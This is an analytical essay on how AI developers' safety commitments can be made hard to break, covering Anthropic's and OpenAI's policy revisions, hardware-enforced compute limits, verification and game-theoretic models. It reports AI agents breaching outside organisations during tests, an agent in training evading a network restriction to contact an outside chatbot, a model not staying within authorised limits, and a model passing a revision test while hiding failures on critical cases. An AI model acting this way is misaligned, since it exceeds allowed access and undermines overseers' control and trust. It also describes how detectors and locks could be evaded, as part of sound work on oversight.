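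Thomas concedes, however, that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, along with much of the original text, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this reflected poor judgement. He also recalls people inside the company discussing something like the replacement version as early as January 2025. For over a year, then, employees had information about how long the commitments might last that readers of the published policy did not.

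Few of these critics think Anthropic should now pause simply because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before it had broken the rule. They object to the idea that a company with a good reason for breaking a promise owes nothing for breaking it. One practical argument for their view is that only the threat of public anger enforced the policy. If people stop being angry whenever a company explains itself well, breaking a promise requires only the effort of writing a good explanation.

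### The incentive not to find danger

Anthropic could avoid a pause without breaking or amending its old policy by not declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold. Williams and Freund report the company's argument that it had an incentive not to declare this, because doing so would trigger very costly precautions or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

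A decision from February 2026 shows how much depended on judgement. Anthropic had to determine whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the threshold of being able to fully automate a junior researcher's work. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do without waiting for a model to reach the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the rules replaced the threshold with a higher one. None of this shows that the decision was wrong, but under version 2.2, which was then in force, the chief executive and another company official had the final say.

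A party can also escape a rule by controlling how it is interpreted, as in the dispute over the Federal Reserve. Let *i* be the penalty for a convenient interpretation. Suppose a developer would lose 100 by declaring that a model has reached a threshold, and the evidence is ambiguous enough to defend either answer. If the expected embarrassment from wrongly denying that the model is dangerous is only 30, the developer will deny it. Making the pause impossible to amend would not help, because the commitment is now only as strong as the smallest of *v*, *a* and *i*. A stricter pause would even increase the pressure on the people doing the tests. To raise *i*, the developer would have to let somebody else decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

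Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

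Their view assumes that Anthropic would not have paused, which they already thought likely. They still see losses. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. Other companies may also weaken their promises without adding the new reports, and Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would be a promise about effort, like Gan's fixed share of computing power.

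### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI has reserved a similar freedom. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

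This clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception because it applies only after a rival has released a system. A release is public, whereas a claim that a rival is about to pass a threshold depends on guesses about its secret work. But the clause still ties a company's precautions to those of the least careful developer. Suppose developers A and B keep their precautions at 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and developer C releases a comparable system at 3. If A and B both have such a clause, each may drop to 4. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once C's system is available, a second one like it may add little risk.

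### Pauses nobody had promised

Developers did stop some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

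OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

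These pauses count against the idea that a developer with discretion will always race. They also fit Karnofsky's claim that a company can respond sensibly to danger without having promised a particular response. However, the companies paused after incidents had harmed or alarmed outsiders, when continuing would have been embarrassing. The 2023 policy was meant to stop development before a dangerous model did anything. The companies also decided how much work to pause and when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so a rival deciding whether to slow down could not know how long the pause would last.

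### The pledges of September 2026

That month Dario Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

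A developer can make this kind of promise more easily than it can commit to a unilateral pause, because it can let evaluators in without falling behind its competitors. The evaluators could also reveal hidden progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but only if they may tell rivals or the public, not just the company's management, when the company has sped up. And since both pledges are voluntary, a company could end the arrangement just when the evaluator had something awkward to report.

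The White House accord has more signatories but is no stronger. Under it, companies "should" have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but there are no penalties if they don't. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. He also said he would name someone to oversee it, but the accord provides no penalties for an overseer to impose. A signatory that ignored it would lose only some reputation, so *v* is low.

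### Whether a harder promise would have held

Anthropic's history is good evidence that competition weakens a unilateral promise that a company is free to revise. The company gave competition as its reason, and its exception for competitors grew with each major version. The history is weaker evidence about how much competition contributed. Karnofsky puts at least as much weight on badly chosen targets, and a company with no rivals might also have abandoned a security standard it did not know how to meet.

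Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before declaring that any model required precautions that weren't yet in place. We don't know whether the company would have paused, used its exception, or found that a model was just below the threshold.

A veto for the Trust would have made it harder for Anthropic to drop the promise, but the chief executive would still have decided whether a model had reached the threshold. If the Trust had controlled that decision too, Anthropic might have stopped. Its rivals could then have stopped as well, or carried on and taken its customers. The race models allow for both outcomes, and no developer at the frontier has yet stopped for long enough to show which would happen.

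Under a stricter rule, Anthropic might also have promised less in 2023. Most of the Philippine smokers turned down a binding contract, and a company that expected an outside body to enforce every word of its policy might likewise have written a much vaguer one, or none. The 11 companies that followed would then have had less to copy.

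## What could make a specification hard to break or change

A developer that wanted to bind itself more tightly than Anthropic did in 2023 would have to choose a commitment device. Suppose it promises never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A rival deciding whether to rely on the promise would want to know who could undo it, what they would lose by undoing it, how fast they could do it, and whether anyone else would notice.

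| Device | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Speed | Can others see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation** | The developer | Lost trust | A day | Only if the breach comes out |
| **Deposit** | The developer | The deposit | A day | Only if someone detects the breach |
| **Statute** | The legislature | Political effort | Weeks to years | Yes |
| **Outside key holders** | Enough holders acting together | Their own standing | Hours to weeks | If they publish decisions |
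| **Locked chips** | Those who sign updates, or anyone who defeats the lock | Agreement, or a difficult attack | Hours to years | Usually |
| **Proof alone** | The owner of the system | Almost nothing | Minutes | Only if others know what is running |

These devices often depend on one another. A deposit, for example, is worth little without a court that will enforce its terms.

### Reputation, deposits and statutes

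Reputation is the easiest commitment device to use, and the developers' published policies relied mostly on it. It works best against an open change of policy, because everyone can read the announcement. It is much less effective against a secret training run, which does not harm the developer's reputation until somebody finds out.

A deposit imposes a financial penalty for breaking the promise. Since 1977, American law has made coal companies post a bond before they open a surface mine, and they get it back once they have restored the land. An AI developer could post a deposit in the same way and lose it if it exceeded the training limit. But if exceeding the limit is worth £20 billion to the developer and there is only a 50 per cent chance of detection, the deposit has to be more than £40 billion to deter it. If the developer could have earned 5 percentage points more by investing that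 money elsewhere, the promise costs it £2 billion a year even if it keeps to the limit.

Once the developer has lost its deposit, it also has no further reason to respect the limit, unless the contract requires another deposit and someone can make the developer pay it. And a developer that expects to gain a permanent lead may decide that the lead is worth more than £40 billion.

A statute can bind every developer in a country at once, so each has less to fear from domestic rivals, but legislators can later amend it. In 1985 the US Congress, worried about federal borrowing, set falling limits on the budget deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. Two years later it loosened the limits, and in 1990, when the automatic cuts would have been enormous, it replaced the scheme. The threat of cuts made the limits hard to violate but didn't stop Congress from changing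 them.

### Giving somebody else a key

Parfit's nobleman made his wife the only person who could revoke his gift of land. A developer could do something similar by encrypting a model so that nobody can run it without a key held by outsiders. Since 1979, cryptographers have known how to split a key among five people so that any three of them, but no fewer, can use it.

Requiring more holders to agree makes a sound limit harder to loosen, but it also makes a mistaken limit harder to fix. Suppose each of the five holders has a 20 per cent chance of giving in when the developer presses them to loosen a sound limit, and that they decide independently. The developer succeeds about 6 per cent of the time if at least three must agree, and almost never if all five must. Now suppose the limit contains a mistake that each holder has a 90 per cent chance of recognising. At least three will agree to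 fix it 99 per cent of the time, but all five will agree only 59 per cent of the time.

These figures are too optimistic if the holders all depend on the developer for income or information, because one campaign could then persuade several of them. The key is useless if the developer has kept an unencrypted copy of the model or can train another one, so the outsiders also need some control over the computers.

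### Rules built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA, describes how chips could enforce such a limit themselves. The idea came from Dalrymple, who co-wrote the report with Ammann and others.

One design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which inspects everything that goes in or out and can block it. When the AI chip finishes part of a training run, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the result, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip's processor adds its own share. If three groups of chips contribute 3, 4 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁵, just under the limit of 10²⁶. The processors block any operation that would take the total over the limit.

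The developer can also prove to a rival that training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or its training methods. This would ease a problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspections that detect cheating also reveal secrets.

If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors make the device erase the secret key it uses to sign receipts. The device can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains why a promise about the future needs this harsher response. A seal that shows tampering is enough to deter an owner who wants to cheat secretly, but an owner who no longer minds being caught would break the seal and carry on.

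The chip can enforce only rules about things it can detect. It can count operations, but it can't detect whether someone using a model to find flaws in a bank's software plans to repair them or rob the bank. A developer might also build one powerful system out of several models that each stay under the limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits cautiously and combining the chips with ordinary inspections.

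### Who can change the rules on a chip

The guarantee processor accepts a new ruleset only if the right parties have signed it. Those parties could be the chip's owner, a single government or a group of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider it simplest to require that a few major powers all sign each change. Every ruleset expires after a period such as three months, and a chip that has not installed a current one stops working. Without an expiry date, an owner could keep an old, looser ruleset for ever.

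Because the rules expire, a power could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of the powers extend the existing rules. If any single power could grant an extension, it might publicly agree to a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three powers, two could still threaten to shut down the third's chips.

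An outside body that wants the power to stop a developer should also give the developer's chips licences that expire, so the chips stop unless they receive new ones. Sending a stop signal is less reliable, because the chips' owner controls the cables and can block it.

Dalrymple's original idea went further. The ruleset would have placed an unamendable constraint on all future rulesets, for example by forbidding any update that made chips report their owners' activities to a government. Dalrymple and the report's other authors concluded that early versions probably could not have such a constraint. Engineers would need to define "reporting to a government" precisely enough for a machine to recognise every disguised form of it, then write the definition into software that nobody could ever repair. They also doubted that the people with power over the rules would agree to give up that power.

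They offer a more modest device, which they call a binding commitment. The owner of some chips accepts a rule that it cannot remove for a fixed period, such as a year, and others can verify that the rule is in place. If each party has agreed to renew well before its term ends, a party that misses the renewal date gives its rivals some warning. Two developers that don't trust each other could also take turns locking a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither risks much by going first.

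### Locks compared with inspections

Chips of this kind can be set up to enforce rules or only to report what they have done. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask which would make an agreement between two powers more stable. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power and winning a race is worth *W*. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens in a race with probability *c*. If the power that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *p*, provided there is no catastrophe, breaking it is worth

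*W*(1 − *c*)*p*

The agreement holds as long as this is less than 1. If *W*, the value of winning, is 1.5 and *c* is 0.1, *p* has to be below 0.74. If *W* is 2, *p* has to be below 0.56. These limits may be too high, because the model treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. A government that expected to survive defeat would have less to lose by racing.

Locks are most useful when a breakout would be fast. Suppose a power with unrestricted chips could gain a decisive lead within hours. The reports would reveal the breach, but the rival would have no time to respond, so *p* might be 0.9. With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 0.1, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.22. If the chips blocked the forbidden work, the power would first have to defeat thousands of enclosures or manufacture new chips, giving its rival months to react. If this lowered *p* to 0.6, the value of breaking the agreement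 would fall to 0.81.

But Aarne and Petrie do not find a breakout within hours particularly plausible at present, and they think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable overall. They worry that one side might secretly discover a flaw that unlocks its own chips while its rival's stay locked. That could raise *p* to 0.85, making a breach worth 1.15. Under an agreement based on reporting, the rival could respond at once because its chips would not be locked. But for the same reason, if such an agreement broke down, both sides could immediately use all their chips for the work it had prohibited.

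Neither kind of agreement can permanently bind a country that makes its own chips. It could start producing chips without guarantee processors, although its rivals would probably notice and would have time to respond.

### How much of this hardware exists

Some parts of the design are already in use. Nvidia sells AI chips with confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and can provide evidence about which software is running. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the complete design, hardware off-switches and licences enforced by the chip as still needing research and development. Most of the mechanisms it rates as highly feasible either monitor chips or enforce rules through administrative procedures.

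Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all the leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing unlocked chips with locked ones would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers started work.

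Adding a guarantee processor to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the processor from the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one such version in less than two years. Changing the chips' built-in software would be faster still, but that software relies on security features that a skilled attacker with physical access may be able to defeat.

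Rivals would also have to trust the factories. One proposal is to thoroughly test one in every thousand devices from the production line. This would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a saboteur who needed a single compromised device to steal a model.

### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors could start work before any of this hardware is ready. If governments let them into data centres, they could count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

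*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining verification work into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the computing a developer declares is what the developer says it is and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

Inspectors could use compute accounting in a known data centre. The developer records every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. They then subtract the confirmed work from what the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 5 million chip-hours would not fit into one month's unexplained hours, but a developer could spread it over 17 months. Inspectors therefore have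 to add up the unexplained hours over time and across every data centre that might be working on the same model.

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence of compliance.

| Layer | How it would help | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Record what each chip does | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
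| **Network taps** | Compare data passing between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Physical sensors** | Compare power use, for example, with declared work | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Encourage staff to report violations | A cheat may need only a few loyal accomplices |
| **Staff interviews** | Expose inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
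| **National intelligence** | Find what a state is hiding | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

According to their report, a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, determined states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready. If each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation and they worked independently, together they would expose 78 per cent of violations. But a small and loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at the same time, so the true figure would probably be lower.

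Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the chip while it was idle and while it ran a trained model, and used these recordings, which included no examples of training, to fit a detector that flags anything that looks different. The detector caught all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds of the start.

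In 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip, the detector raised one false alarm. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine readings from many chips before deciding what to investigate.

The detector also depends on its recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to control what the chip runs during the recording. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts.

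*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device on each cable would compute a short digital fingerprint of everything that passes through and send it to the inspectors. The developer would keep the original data. Inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and have a secure facility check the data behind it. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

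Each side could watch the signals through simple optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. This is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden training run out of the data centre through the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the run itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

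### What a proof adds

A mathematical proof could replace some of this checking, but only for a program that everyone knows is running. Suppose the drug company from earlier proves that its design program never proposes a molecule above the toxicity cap. Even a perfect proof does not stop the company from running a different program on a second computer.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that permits an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. A chip could run only programs that come with a proof of safety, or a laboratory machine could block the synthesis of dangerous molecules. A "meta-contract" would set the conditions for creating or changing other contracts. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this security would hold even against a superintelligent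 AI, because no amount of intelligence would let it do something provably impossible.

This reasoning is right about the mathematics, but the hardware also has to behave as the proof assumes. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers have made a chip accept unauthorised software by disturbing its power supply at exactly the right moment. A proof about the software would not cover that attack unless the mathematical model included the power supply. The owner can also use hardware without a contract, so provable contracts depend on the same control over chip production as guarantee processors do. Whoever writes the meta-contract also has to decide who can amend the rules.

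Even a perfect gatekeeper could not approve every safe program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The proof builds on Turing's discovery that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

One of his examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. In almost three centuries, nobody has proved it or found an exception. The program in the example checks the even numbers one by one and opens the safe only if it finds an exception, so it is harmless if the conjecture is true. A gatekeeper can detect a violation when the safe opens, but even after a billion harmless steps it can't determine what the next step will do. To approve the program, it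 would have to prove the conjecture.

If the rule applies only to a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can always reach an answer. But for some programs, this takes about as long as running those steps.

Pérez-Acle does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the problem seldom arose, because it mostly affects programs deliberately designed to be difficult. A gatekeeper can also require developers to write their programs in a form that makes the proof possible, but it will then reject some harmless programs because nobody has proved them safe.

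Any fixed set of rules that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe ones, so people will want to add programs as they find new proofs of safety. Adding a program with a valid proof does not weaken the specification, but changing the definition of "safe" might. A developer could therefore make the definition hard to amend and leave the list of approved programs open.

### A protected core

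Some specifications were written for conditions that change, so a longer list of approved programs is not enough. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies software that lets an AI system propose revisions to a specification but keeps part of it fixed.

Suppose a hospital rule requires staff to record a response within five minutes of certain alarms. The rule's core might specify that a low-oxygen alarm always counts and that staff must always respond. The AI system can propose adding other alarms or changing the time limit within a set range, but it cannot remove anything in the core. Each alarm stays under the version of the rule in force when it sounded, so a hospital that missed a five-minute deadline on Monday could not excuse itself by adopting a ten-minute one on Tuesday.

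The core can stay in the text and still fail in practice. Suppose the revised rule covers 950 routine alarms and 50 low-oxygen alarms, and staff answer 98 per cent of the routine alarms in time but only 40 per cent of the low-oxygen ones. The overall success rate is about 95 per cent, so the revision will pass a test that requires 90 per cent, even though staff miss most of the low-oxygen alarms, which matter most.

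Lanotte proposes testing the protected cases separately, using data collected after the AI system has chosen its revision. He also limits the total chance of wrongly approving revisions over the life of the system. In his experiments, an AI model that ranked revisions by overall success produced the hidden failure, although no one had designed it to cheat. The experiments used artificial data, and the statistical guarantee extends to future cases only if conditions stay stable.

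A rule against releasing systems that fail a safety test could make the ban its fixed core and leave the test open to revision. But the developer could then make the ban meaningless by weakening the test, so someone would need to check separately that each new test still caught the most dangerous systems. Lanotte's scheme also prevents only the AI system that proposes the revisions from changing the core. The developer would still need outside key holders, locked chips or a law to stop the owner from replacing the whole program.

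### The DAO

In 2016, the people who ran Ethereum had to decide what to do when a program that was supposed to be unchangeable went wrong. Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers that keep a shared record of who owns a currency called ether. They also run programs called smart contracts, which normally nobody can alter after launch.

One of these programs, The DAO, was an investment fund without managers. It raised ether worth about $150 million, roughly 14 per cent of all the ether in existence. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

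On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a flaw that made the program pay out repeatedly before it updated the account balance. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. In one sense the thief broke no rule, because the program did exactly what its code specified. Someone claiming to be the thief made this argument in an anonymous letter.

The program had no procedure for returning the money, but it made the thief wait about four weeks before withdrawing it. During that time, Ethereum's developers proposed changing the record itself. In an informal vote weighted by ether held, 87 per cent supported the change. Only 5.5 per cent of all ether was represented, and a single address accounted for about a quarter of the votes in favour.

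On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved the money to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority objected that the whole point of Ethereum was that nobody could do this, and they kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still had the money. Programmers call this kind of split a fork.

The DAO's code could not be amended, but the owners of the computers it ran on could agree to run something else. Such a change was still not easy to make. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a smart contract used by many digital wallets, freezing about 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million. The owners of the frozen ether asked for a rescue like The DAO's. In a vote the following spring, weighted by ether held, 55 per cent opposed the rescue, and the ether stayed frozen. The accident affected only about half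 a per cent of all ether, so many fewer people had a reason to want the record changed than in the case of The DAO.

A specification enforced by locked chips would depend on the states that sign the updates and the companies that make the chips. A single developer that wanted to escape the specification would have to persuade them or defeat the lock.

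## How tightly to bind

Any lock can trap people who have broken no rule, as happened to the owners of the frozen ether. It blocks good amendments, which correct mistakes, as well as bad ones, which people make because they are tempted. A lock is worth having if the harm it prevents by blocking bad amendments outweighs the benefit lost by blocking good ones.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the owners of a safety specification will one day make a bad amendment that does 10 units of harm, and a 10 per cent chance that they will need an amendment that does 20 units of good. A lock that blocks every amendment prevents 3 units of harm on average and gives up 2 units of good, so it is worth having. If the chance of needing the good amendment is 20 per cent, the lock gives up 4 units of good and is no longer worth having. The break-even point is 15 per cent, and nobody can predict that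 precisely whether an AI specification will need amending.

The value of a rule depends less on the forecast if the rule blocks mostly bad amendments. Suppose a compulsory delay stops 60 per cent of the bad amendments and 10 per cent of the good ones. The delay is worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 in the first case and 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 in the second, while the lock is worth 1 and −1. The lock does better if a bad amendment could cause irreversible harm. If the harm is 100 instead of 10, the lock prevents an expected loss of 30 and the delay prevents 18. But blocking a correction can also be ruinous, as it was when Argentina had no orderly way out of its currency board.

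### A limit with freedom inside it

People tempted to break a rule often know more than anyone else about whether it still makes sense. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best rule for someone in this position. They consider a person who has to divide money between spending and saving. Before deciding, the person learns something nobody else can observe, such as how badly they need the money this year, but is also tempted to spend too much.

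Binding is difficult because only the person tempted to spend knows whether the need is real. If an outsider could verify the need, the person could sign a contract in advance that allowed more spending only when it was justified. Amador and colleagues point out that governments have the same problem when they know more than voters about the need for public spending but are inclined to overspend.

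An AI developer could have this problem when it divides its computing power between making its systems more capable and safer. Let *c* be the share it uses for capabilities and θ the value of capability research that year. In advance, the developer wants to maximise θ ln *c* + ln(1 − *c*), where the logarithms mean that each extra unit of computing power adds less than the one before. When it makes the division, it gives safety only a fraction β of its proper weight. Suppose β is 0.8 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

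| Value of capability research (θ) | Best share for capabilities | Share the tempted developer wants | Share under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| **1.0** | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| **1.5** | 60% | 65% | 56% |

The best rule here caps the capability share at about 56 per cent, which guarantees safety research at least 44 per cent, and lets the developer choose any split within that limit. It leaves smaller excesses uncorrected, because a rule strict enough to correct them would also stop the developer from responding to what it has learned.

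A cap of 60 per cent would block nothing worthwhile, because even the highest possible θ would not justify a larger share. But the developer would take the full 60 per cent whenever θ was above 1.2. The average θ in those years is 1.35, which justifies only 57 per cent. Lowering the cap therefore helps until it is right on average for the years in which it binds. That happens at 56 per cent, where the cap binds in half of all years and is about 4 percentage points too low in the very best ones.

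A stronger temptation, meaning a lower β, calls for a tighter cap. The cap falls to 52 per cent if β is 0.6 and rises to 59 per cent if β is 0.95, in which case it binds in only about one year in seven.

Amador and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind is always part of the best rule if there is an upper bound on θ. It is the whole of the best rule if and only if

(1 − β)θ*f*(θ) + *F*(θ)

keeps rising until the limit starts to bind. Here *F*(θ) is the probability that the value is θ or lower, and *f*(θ) is its density, which measures how common values near θ are. When β is 0.8, the condition fails if the density falls by more than 6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in θ. In that case, the developer could improve the rule by also banning a range of shares below the cap. Years that would have fallen in the banned range would move to one end of it or the other, and more of them would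 move down than up, because lower values of θ are so much more common.

The upper bound on θ matters more for AI. Amador and colleagues show that if θ has no upper bound and extreme needs are common enough, complete freedom can be best, because any limit will sometimes block something enormously valuable. A developer that has promised to limit its research on viruses might need to exceed the limit during a pandemic. It is much harder to think of a good reason to publish a model that helps amateurs make a virus. The case for a fixed limit is therefore stronger for publishing such models than for virus research.

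### A fixed floor and adjustable detail

A specification built on this model would resemble Lanotte's protected core, with a floor that the developer cannot lower and details that it can change. The developer might have to devote at least 44 per cent of its computing power to safety research, but it could still choose its safety projects or respond to a newly discovered danger without asking anyone.

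The only temptation in the model is towards too little safety, so the amendment rule can make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. The drug company's research director could lower the toxicity cap from 10 to 5 in an afternoon, but would need somebody else's permission to raise it to 50. This suits a rule that binds only the company that wrote it. But if five developers write a rule for the whole industry, they may be tempted to tighten it to keep out a sixth.

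The floor also has to apply to something inspectors can measure. A developer could meet the 44 per cent requirement by relabelling capability research as safety research, especially since some projects are both. Inspectors could count the chips assigned to each project, but someone who understood the work would have to decide how to classify it.

A developer that underestimates its own temptation will set the floor too low, much as many of the Philippine savers chose penalties that were too small. A developer unsure of its estimate has a reason to ask an outsider to set the floor.

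### When power shifts after the bargain

In that model, one party binds itself against its own bias. The case for ruling out amendment altogether is stronger when two rivals make a bargain and one later becomes much more powerful.

Suppose A and B are competing for control of a valuable resource, and each has an even chance of winning all of it. Each values a share *s* at √*s*, so the first half is worth more to it than the second. Gambling on the outcome gives each an expected value of 0.50, while an even split gives each √0.5, or 0.71, so both prefer to split. But once A can see that it is going to win, keeping the bargain is worth 0.71 to it and taking everything is worth 1, so A will amend the bargain if it can. B knows this from the start, so A's promise of an even split is worth nothing to B.

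This kind of problem can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that a rising state may be unable to promise that it won't exploit its future strength. The declining state then attacks early, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for such breakdowns, which is that power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together gain by not fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of what A and B are disputing, and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 40 to 70 per cent. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original total. If B waits, A will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving B at most 0.44. If B cares enough about the long run, it fights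 now, and A can expect only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If A could bind itself never to demand more than half, B would get 0.5 and have no reason to attack. A would get 0.5 too, which is much better than 0.32. A therefore benefits from losing the power to change the deal, even though it will want that power back as soon as it is stronger.

An advantage in striking first can also cause the shift in power, because a state that negotiates today gives its rival the chance to attack tomorrow. If whoever attacks has a 65 per cent chance of winning, attacking is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total to either side, so no division can give both sides at least what they expect from attacking. In the AI models, a secret breakout has much the same effect.

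Some concessions shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. A country that gave up its AI chips in return for a promise would face a similar risk. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* claims that such commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

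An unamendable rule has an advantage over one that can be amended with both sides' consent. Requiring consent lets B refuse an amendment, but a much stronger A could threaten B until it agreed. If the agreement has no procedure for amendment, A gains nothing by forcing B to sign an amendment.

The advantage disappears if A can break the rule. Powell makes a similar point about arbitration, which can replace a fight only if the loser can't reject the result. Fearon mentions that the rising state could instead give up some of the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A country with a lead in AI could likewise cap its own stock of chips, which would reduce the shift in power and make the promise easier to keep.

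### Forethought's case for early deals

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its scenario, one of them eventually gains a lead in AI so large that nobody can stop it from taking nearly everything. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

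If the chances are even, each country values the gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000. A deal is worthwhile to both if it guarantees them only 200 units in total, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

| The favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 9,800 | 98% |
| **90%** | 6,016 | 60% |
| **95%** | 3,688 | 37% |
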